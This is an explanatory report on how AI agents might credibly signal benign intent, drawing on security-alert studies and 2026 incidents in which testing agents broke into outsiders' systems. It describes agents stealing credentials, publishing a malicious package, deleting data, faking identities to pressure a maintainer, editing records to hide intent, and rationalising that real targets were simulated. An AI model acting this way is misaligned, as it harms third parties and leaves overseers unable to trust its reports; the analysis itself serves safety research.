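# How AI Agents Can Credibly Signal Benign Intent When Their Actions Look Adversarial

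## Why can a harmless AI agent look like an attacker?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account, that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. When a step fails, the agent can try another without human input. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its target is the system it acts on, together with that system's owner.

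Some of the work that principals give to agents looks like an attack because it is an authorized attack. In a penetration test, someone attacks a system with the owner's consent to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The actions themselves therefore do little to distinguish a tester from a criminal. The difference lies in an agreement that isn't visible to the system under attack, and in what the tester does with the results. Other work resembles an attack only by accident, which is common in ordinary programming.

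An honest agent and a hostile one can do the same things in the same order. The problem of credible benign intent is finding something that the honest agent, or its principal, could show a stranger but that a dishonest one could not show just as easily. A signal is an act or message that a sender makes to change what a receiver believes. Here the receiver is the stranger, who must decide whether to believe the signal.

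### What the alarms pick up

A defender can observe a program's actions, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, but not their purpose. Security software once relied mainly on recognising known malicious files, but many intruders no longer use any. The security company CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers used valid passwords and the tools already on the machine, a practice that defenders call living off the land (LOTL). According to *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, published by government agencies, this works well partly because many organisations have no record of what normal activity on their networks looks like. Vendors responded with rules that detect actions intruders perform often and legitimate software hardly ever does, such as decrypting the passwords saved in a browser.

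AI agents have made it less rare for harmless software to behave like an attacker. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, examines seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the behavioural engine that Sophos runs on customers' Windows machines. It sorts the rule hits triggered by programs that an AI agent had started, using the categories of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It counts machines rather than events, so an agent that repeats one command a hundred times does not distort the figures. Among rules that block an action, credential access made up 56.2% of the hits and execution (running code in ways that attackers favour) 28.8%. Among rules that only record an action, defence evasion was the most common category at 38.5%, followed by command and control (an intruder's communication with machines under attack) at 34.0%.

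The most frequently triggered credential rule, which accounted for 42.6% of that group, fires when a program asks Windows to decrypt a browser's stored credentials. Some of those hits came from GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, whose browsing feature does this to automate a browser session. Sophos considered the activity almost certainly benign but thought the rule should have fired. In another case, a user started Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with permission requests turned off. The agent shut down the browser's processes, ran a script that read the browser's credential store, and listed the credentials held by Windows itself. Sophos remarked that this sequence alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call.

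OpenAI's coding agent Codex set off Sophos's detection engine while downloading the Python installer from python.org, the language's official site. It first tried certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also download files, and the engine blocked it. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, and ten minutes after that with several more variations. When those were blocked too, it switched within three seconds to bitsadmin, another Windows utility, which a different rule blocked. Intruders commonly use both utilities to bring in malicious files. The switch between them matters more, because defenders had treated a change of method after a block as the mark of a live human attacker. A simple script would just fail, but an agent also changes method because it is built to get past failures.

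These percentages describe only the make-up of the alarms. They don't measure how often an agent sets one off, and Sophos did not publish a count of machines. The data cover one week, one vendor's customers and one operating system, and Sophos calls the work a first pass and the shift "not large yet". The verdict of "benign" also depends on analysts reading the context, which in one case was not enough. The coding tool Cursor had tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, where it would run every time the machine started. The file name suggested an application called EZConvert, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents.

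*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports the proportion of false alarms in a larger dataset, about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, a company that triages alerts. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks without an attacker, and 0.02%, or roughly fifteen alerts, as real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. At one customer, a coding agent setting up its command-line environment triggered a single rule that produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict.

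Intezer is a vendor assessing its own data, but even with a generous margin of error, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. Its system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without an analyst seeing them. That is sensible when so few alerts are real attacks, but it also means a hostile agent could go unnoticed. Most of these agents belonged to employees working on their own company's machines, where an agent is very likely to be harmless. A defender can't assume the same of an unknown agent arriving from the internet.

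*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a simple reason to doubt that better rules could solve this. Let β be a program's observable behaviour (the processes it starts, the number and timing of its connections) and ι the identities attached to it (whose software it is, which service it connects to). Two programs a and b are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector f that uses only β must then return f(a) = f(b), so it flags either both programs or neither.

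Canale and Soulis built three pairs of agents and harmless twins, making each twin by pointing the agent's script at an ordinary web service instead of an AI model. Two rules that looked for a secure connection plus a command shell flagged all three twins. Their own detector, which also checks which service the program connects to, flagged none. The trial was tiny, with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation, and they concede that finer features, such as the timing of a model's replies, might separate real agents from real scripts.

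Canale and Soulis wanted to tell agents from other software. Telling honest agents from hostile ones is harder. Their detector relied on which servers a program connects to, but an intruder's copy of Claude Code connects to the same Anthropic servers as a developer's. Whether a tool is authorized, they write, is "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". Exempting known agents by name doesn't help much either. The Hacker News reports that Sophos would make exceptions only for routine execution noise, tie them to the agent's process, workspace or download source, and keep the credential rules on for everyone. That seems right, given that Canale and Soulis evaded one of their test rules just by renaming a program.

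### Who is it, is it allowed, and what is it trying to do?

A receiver who meets an unfamiliar agent can ask about its identity, authorization and intent, and a reassuring answer about one doesn't guarantee a reassuring answer about the others. Identity is which agent this is and who is responsible for it. Authorization is permission for an action from someone entitled to give it, and its scope is the systems, methods and times the permission covers. Intent is what the agent or its principal is trying to bring about. When applying the word to software, this report follows Reid and colleagues, who use such terms for patterns of behaviour and their effects without implying a human-like mind.

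An agent can look like an attacker even when its identity is known. One agent in Fishbein's data needed to read a single token from a Mac's password store, but it exported every secret in the store to a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but the agent had gone far beyond what the job required.

An agent with legitimate access can still serve a harmful goal. The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which researchers got a coding agent to run an attacker's code by planting instructions in material it would read. Security software can miss this because the agent is working inside its user's trusted session. In a more everyday case, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority to issue refunds up to a certain sum does not settle whether it should issue a particular refund in the circumstances.

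An agent can also look like an attacker when the developer using it means no harm but the company hasn't permitted what it does. At another company, an AI code editor opened a tunnel from an internal machine to the public internet, using the developer's own account with the tunnelling service. Fishbein judged that the intent was benign but that the tunnel did expose the company's network.

Outsiders can seldom judge intent so confidently. In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw broke into the automated build systems of open-source projects, including some from Microsoft and DataDog, and stole credentials that allowed changes to the code. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent". Robinson's warning to the open-source community,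 *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), called the same activity an "autonomous attack campaign". The operator may have thought of it as research, but the projects' maintainers could judge only by the break-ins and a label that anybody could have written.

People readily mistake evidence on one of these questions for an answer to another. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to identical input. A permission check can establish that an action falls within a rule, but *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that it provides only an estimate of the user's intent. Good conduct so far is also inconclusive, because an agent may behave well while it plans something else, as *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) points out. The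 paper compares the problem to malware analysis, where a scheduled task may be an attacker's foothold or ordinary automation, and an upload may be theft or a backup.

### Who has to decide

The obvious receiver of the agent's signal is the target's defender, who has logs, very little time, and usually no way to contact the agent's principal. If the agent is carrying out a test, someone in the defender's own organisation may know about it.

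Third parties are worse off when a test spills over onto their systems without their consent, as happened when AI testing agents reached outsiders in 2026. Proof that the agent had permission to attack somebody else doesn't help them. They need to know who is responsible for the agent and how to make it stop.

An AI model can also be the one that has to judge intent, when someone asks it to help with an attack and says the work is legitimate. The Hacker News mentions an attacker, documented by Sophos, who used AI agents, one of them running on Claude Opus 4.5, to build malware and test it against endpoint security products. A security firm checking its own product might ask for much the same thing, and the model often has little beyond the text of the request to tell the two apart.

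Two agents that bargain or compete on behalf of different principals can also obstruct each other through misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues find that agents cannot tell this from hostility when no authority vouches for anyone. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which hidden deceivers try to pass as cooperative players. AI agents in the deceiver's role won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly even among competent humans. Reid and colleagues recommend distrust as the default, which protects the agent deciding whom to trust but requires an honest stranger to prove that it is benign.

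### Why a tester may not want to be recognised

An honest agent running a penetration test sometimes cannot announce itself without ruining the test. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes overt tests, which the organisation's IT staff know about, from covert tests, which upper management has approved without the staff's knowledge. Overt testing is cheaper, less risky and more common, but covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security because the staff are not on their guard. To stay unnoticed, covert testers slow their scans and other actions, as a careful criminal would.

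The tester has permission, usually in written rules of engagement, but the staff whose vigilance is being tested cannot see it. NIST describes an arrangement in which a trusted third party who knows about the test makes sure that staff who notice something do not start responding to an attack before someone has verified that it is real. This lets the tester stay unrecognised while giving the staff someone who can tell them whether the alarm is genuine.

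## What did the targets see when AI testing agents reached them?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents run by three organisations reached the systems of outsiders who had not agreed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, were testing or training their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well several companies' models could hack. None of the three set out to attack outsiders, but some of the outsiders saw an intrusion. Others saw nothing and learned of it much later from the organisation responsible.

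### Hugging Face and the intruder without a name

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-July its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, linked several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Over a weekend, an autonomous system of agents had run code on the company's servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Staff reconstructed this from more than 17,000 recorded events using an open model, after the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work.

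Hugging Face learned a good deal from the events about how the attacker worked, but almost nothing about who had sent it. The tooling looked like a framework made for security research. The model behind it was "still not known", and Hugging Face could not tell whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model without any. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement.

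The disclosure also mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", though the decoys may not have been deliberate. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security-training organisation SANS about a post-mortem he co-wrote, describes logs full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, the software intruders use to hide on a machine. The agents didn't mean to mislead anyone with this material, but responders couldn't tell it from signs of real damage, so they rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Someone who knew the benchmark might have spared them part of that work, though hardly all of it, since the agents had gained deep access.

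OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, an alert on 19 July led its staff to unusual activity inside the company's research network, connected with ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies that reply as the moment when OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source on 21 July. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month,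 and a more capable research model.

Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The name was evidence about the attacker's identity, but it was a trace rather than a signal because nobody had left it as a message. A company's server name in an attacker's files can mean that the company sent the attacker or that it is another victim. Here both were true, since the agents had also broken into that server.

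Tracing the connections back would have led to a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose machine the agents had worked from. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face later amended its account to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had inferred it might host the benchmark's solutions and were trying to cheat by taking them. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

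The agents showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to cloud services carried a setting that simulates the action without performing it. Carreira took this as a sign that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It is fair evidence of caution but weaker evidence of good intentions, because an intruder could also use a simulated command to learn whether stolen credentials would permit the real one. The agents were also not cautious throughout. By OpenAI's own account, they downloaded four private code repositories and modified a private repository. The restraint was of little use to the defenders at the time, because they had to find evidence of it among thousands of actions, most of which had failed.

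Schneier writes that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis. The actions would have been identical, and when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it had no way to rule that scenario out. Identifying the sender would not have undone any damage, but it would have helped the company anticipate further threats.

### Break-ins that the targets had not noticed

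OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It later found a fourth incident.

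Two of the three organisations had replied by then, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The earliest incidents dated from April, so an organisation could have gone about three months without knowing that an AI agent had been in its systems.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security contests in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

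In the first incident, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real web domain. Over four runs, the model Opus 4.7 collected credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. The model had not known the company existed when it published the package, but it used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

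That last model stopped on its own when it worked out that its target was real and unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic counts this as the behaviour it most wants to see, but admits that the model should have stopped sooner. A defender watching the logs would have seen only that the intruder's activity stopped, which also happens when an intruder has got what they wanted.

The models could not have sent a reliable signal even if someone had told them to. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A note from either model saying this was only a test could have been sincere but misleading. Anthropic and Irregular could have sent a correct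 one, but neither knew until late July that there was anything to report.

### A software maintainer and several invented people

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had run the two models a similar number of times (43 and 35), so the number of runs alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap is still weak evidence of a difference between the models, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

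That agent was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a code-hosting site. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their coding assistants to run the code.

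The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world damage, but it concedes that several cases came close and that avoiding damage in them depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when their monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had interacted with. Until then, those users had little way of knowing that the stranger pressing them was test software run by a government institute.

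AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting on real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its limits, but in others it behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Medicare and the email that nobody read

OpenAI had asked the agent that broke into an Australian government website to research medical spending, not to take a security test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

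OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that the agency learned of the incident from that email.

The email was quite good as a signal. It named OpenAI, described what the model had done on the server, and reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records or deleted data. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email at 2.42am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* is for public reports of weaknesses that can lead to an attack, but this attack had already happened.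 Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They spent several days checking that the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious cyber activity were not designed to identify or respond to an incident like this one. Officials found the incident harder to classify because there was no enemy, and they were slow to consider its wider implications. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026),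 OpenAI apologised on 28 September for the unauthorised access and how it was handled.

Counted from an agent's first known action, the targets waited between a few days and about three months to learn who was responsible.

| Case | What the target could observe | How it learned who was responsible | How long that took | What a truthful signal would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Thousands of automated actions, stolen credentials, code resembling rootkits | OpenAI asked about leaked credentials, and the two companies compared evidence | 11 days | An earlier call to OpenAI, and help in telling benchmark code from malware |
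| Organisations reached by Claude | Traces in their logs, which the two that replied had not noticed | Anthropic contacted them after reviewing its records | About three months for the earliest | Little at the time, since nobody was watching; later, a name to find in the logs |
| Open-source project | A suspicious code change, and several accounts pressing for its approval | AISI and GitHub notified the users | At least three days | One known sender in place of several apparent supporters, and an institute to call |
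| Medicare portal | Unusual requests, and a small test file on the server | OpenAI emailed a public inbox | 83 days, then about 36 hours before staff saw the email | A chance to close the weakness in June |

### Permission, or only a number to call

In every case a principal had approved the agent's task, and in three of the four the task was a test of hacking ability. But a principal can only give permission for what it controls. OpenAI could let its agents attack a practice target, but not Hugging Face's servers or an Australian government portal, whose owners had authorized nothing. Hugging Face would have been right to remove the agents even if they had truthfully announced that they were part of an approved OpenAI evaluation.

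An honest label could at least have identified a responsible party and explained how to reach it. A target can use that information without trusting the agent, and can keep blocking the agent while it makes the call. It should heed a request to let the agent proceed only if someone entitled to speak for the target has agreed to the test, as management has in the covert tests that NIST describes.

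Hugging Face might have made the call early. The first recovered actions date from 9 July, and OpenAI places the compromise of production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Lee's account for SANS, the early probing produced only weak alerts, each too minor for staff to act on. OpenAI's name and a telephone number on one of those probes might have persuaded someone to look. This is a guess, but adding the label would have taken very little effort, and the intrusion went on for days.

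A call helps only if the person who answers is willing to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff could have stopped one on 27 June, when a monitoring tool warned them of scanning inside the research network. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. Knowing whose agent it was seems to have reassured them, but they should have asked whether anyone had permitted the scanning. At AISI, by contrast, the evaluation team began investigating the alert within minutes and shut everything down within the hour.

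A label might also not have stayed attached to the traffic. If OpenAI's network had added it to the agents' outgoing traffic, it would probably have been lost once they were working from a machine hosted by Modal. If the agents had to add it themselves, they would have had to be willing to do so and right about where they were. For targets that weren't watching, a label in the traffic would have mattered less than prompt notice from the principal, sent to someone whose job is to read it.

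The open-source maintainer had the opposite problem. There was plenty of reassurance, but one agent had manufactured it. The agent made it look as though several people wanted the change accepted, and it tidied its own record when doubts arose. All of this took little effort, so the maintainer was right to refuse the code despite the number of accounts supporting it. Anyone designing a label for honest agents has to assume that dishonest ones will copy it. In February, hackerbot-claw was already calling itself a research agent while it stole credentials.

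The harm a copied label can do depends on how defenders respond to it. If they learned to ignore alarms labelled as an OpenAI evaluation, every intruder would use the label. A forger gains much less if defenders keep blocking the agent while they call OpenAI on a number they have looked up independently. OpenAI would tell them the agent isn't its own, and they would have lost a few minutes. This assumes that OpenAI knows what its agents are doing. Had Hugging Face asked on 17 July, OpenAI would probably have denied responsibility in good faith.

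## Can an agent's own account of its purpose be believed?

The simplest signal an agent can give is a statement of what it is doing, for whom and why. A hostile agent can make the same statement just as easily, so a stranger has good reason to doubt it. An honest agent's statement may also be wrong. For example, some Claude models mistook real companies' systems for part of an exercise, and would have given a wrong account of what they were doing.

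Anthropic could study this closely because it had the full records of those runs, including the reasoning the models wrote out between actions, which researchers call a chain of thought. At first Anthropic largely accepted that reasoning as accurate. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' conduct. But at the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as a likely problem and left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

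Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July claim on 9 September. The company regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed them to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. By then it had tested the models' accounts in several other ways, and some of those accounts had done poorly.

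### Questioning an agent after the event

Anthropic questioned a model by cutting off a transcript partway through, inserting a message from a human and sampling the model's reply. To find out what had caused an action, it edited the transcript, for instance by adding evidence that a website was real, and let the model continue from there many times. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the responses of the systems under attack. Researchers also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, for signs of anything the models had not written down.

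These methods have weaknesses. The model's answers depended on the wording of the question, and it often replied differently to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about the internet. A replay starts from a transcript in which the agent may already be misbehaving, and the model may simply continue that behavior. AI graders sorted most of the results, and Anthropic could not check all of their work by hand. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

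There were also only four incidents, covering seven runs, and most of the analysis concerns one transcript from each of three incidents. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Opus 4.7 and the permission nobody had given

Opus 4.7 got most of the facts right. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without success. It then turned to the site of a real company with the same name as the fictional one, where it downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. The model described the site as real throughout its written reasoning.

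Anthropic questioned the model at various points in the attack. When asked whether this was a real operating company, the model answered yes in 89% of samples and was unsure in the rest. When asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it answered yes in 75% of samples and was unsure in the other 25%. It was less confident when asked a more open question. On average, it gave a 47% probability that a real company had made an arrangement with the exercise's organisers, 27% that someone had built the system for the exercise, and 25% that the company it was attacking had nothing to do with the exercise.

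Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system. In every sample, the model conceded that it did not have permission. In one exchange, it had first put the probability that it was authorized at 95%, because it took being in an exercise with a set target as authorization. One question later, it said that it should have stopped when it reached a real system, listed actions it should not have taken, and stopped looking for the flag.

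The second question was leading because it described the target as a real company's system and asked what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant of permission. A model inclined to agree with its questioner might have backed down for that reason alone. Anthropic reports no comparison with an agent that did have permission, so nobody knows how often the same question would lead an honest tester to give up a valid claim. Still, the concession was correct, and the model already had the relevant facts but had not connected them. When Anthropic replayed key moments without asking anything, the model questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

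If the company had noticed the intruder and asked about its purpose, the model could have truthfully answered, "I am solving a security exercise." Its account of its intent was accurate, but it was wrong about its authorization. A defender who took the stated intent as evidence of authorization would have let the attack continue.

Anthropic also changed what the model could see just before it acted and measured how often the model then acted against the real site.

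| What the replay contained | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original transcript | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

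More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already classed it as real and treated whether it was off limits as a separate question. The banner cut activity by two-thirds, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading. The operator's note, which was more forceful and appeared as a message from the user, stopped all activity.

This gives some support to the model's account. If its claim to be authorized had been an excuse, contradicting the claim should have made little difference to what it did. The results also suggest that it is worth stating on the target system itself that testing is forbidden, which is easy to do and may lead an agent that entered by mistake to leave. But an agent's response to such a banner is a poor test of its intent, since this well-meaning agent still ignored it in almost a quarter of the replays and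 a hostile one could withdraw to avoid attention.

### Mythos 5 and the internet it called a simulation

Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package on PyPI, maintained by contrast that nothing it touched was real. To test whether the model could have known better, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it each output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of cases it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it didn't address whether it was real.

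That comparison is slightly unfair to the agent. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, while the agent was busy with a task and had a prompt stating that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts such a prompt has some reason to interpret odd evidence as part of the exercise. But this model interpreted nearly everything that way. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which should have raised doubts about whether it was still doing the exercise.

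The answers also depended on when Anthropic asked. The model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed itself to uploading the package, in about 15% by action 250, and in close to 0% when it published the package, around action 1,400. The package began running on outsiders' machines at that point, so anyone there who had questioned the agent would have received its most confident and least accurate account. The rate rose again, to about 40%, after the software condensed the transcript to save space. The model's account changed because it could see a different amount of its own history, although the outside world had not changed.

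The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). Anthropic calls the effect small but thinks the model may suppress such concerns when communicating with people. The model may instead have taken the invitation to write privately as a request for doubts. Either way, a defender would ask without promising privacy, and so would probably get the less forthcoming answer.

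When the model acknowledged some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7% of these cases. In 56%, it withdrew the acknowledgment and said the environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After a reminder that it had promised not to take the step against a real target, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

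The replays are the best reason to doubt that the model's stated belief was driving its behaviour. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The model then remarked that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays whether Anthropic added evidence that the system was real, evidence that it was fake, or no evidence.

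Edited transcripts can understate an effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten sentences inserted into models' reasoning changed decisions little and erratically, while sentences that the model itself might have produced at that point had much larger effects. Anthropic mostly edited what Mythos 5 saw, rather than what it had written, but an inserted certificate could seem just as out of place. In this case the model commented on the evidence, so it clearly noticed it, and the weak effect on its actions is harder to blame on the editing.

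The belief still mattered, however. When one line of output made clear that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. It seems to have been willing to avoid real targets, but only once it could no longer find a way to call them simulated. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so "lying" is too strong a word for what it did, but it wasn't just an honest mistake either. Such reasoning can also persuade an automated monitor that nothing is wrong.

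### Promises that did not last

A receiver might care less about an agent's beliefs than about its commitments, and an agreement to stay within scope could be enough. Anthropic tested something close to this by inserting a user message that told Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next move, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% after three turns. Without the message, it never stopped.

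Three turns is very little in a run of almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues because it has been continuing, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. So even if an agent sincerely acknowledges its limits, that may not be useful assurance about what it will do a few hours later. The operator has to repeat the limits or enforce them in a way that doesn't rely on the agent's attention.

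The wording of the limits matters too. In the original prompts, the models were falsely told that there was no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat the real internet as fake. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"). An instruction still applies when a mistake in the network settings has made a description of the environment untrue.

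An agent can keep to the letter of a promise never to attack real systems if it also decides which systems are real, so the promise offers little protection. Anthropic asked the unreleased research model in the third incident whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, the model said it would not attack a real target. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

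This model had at least investigated the question. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing whether the internet it could reach was genuine, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. A separate copy that assessed the same observations one at a time judged 66% of them to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic pointed out this double standard, the model admitted at least some bias in every response, and in 28% of responses it changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real. It was much more candid under questioning than Mythos 5.

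In July, Anthropic presented this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. In replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which made the original decision look more like luck. Anthropic adds that an agent with a small chance of stopping at each step may well stop eventually if those chances are fairly independent, but neither a defender nor the model's principal could rely on that.

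### Looking inside the model

If an agent's words are unreliable, its activations might offer a way to check them. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes in writing what a set of activations seems to represent. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description included an indication that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

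Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, which seems fair because the first tool can produce false details and the second scores single words without context. Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in answers where Mythos 5 denied doing harm, and found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 (4%). Some of the tool's descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the tool may only have been describing that text.

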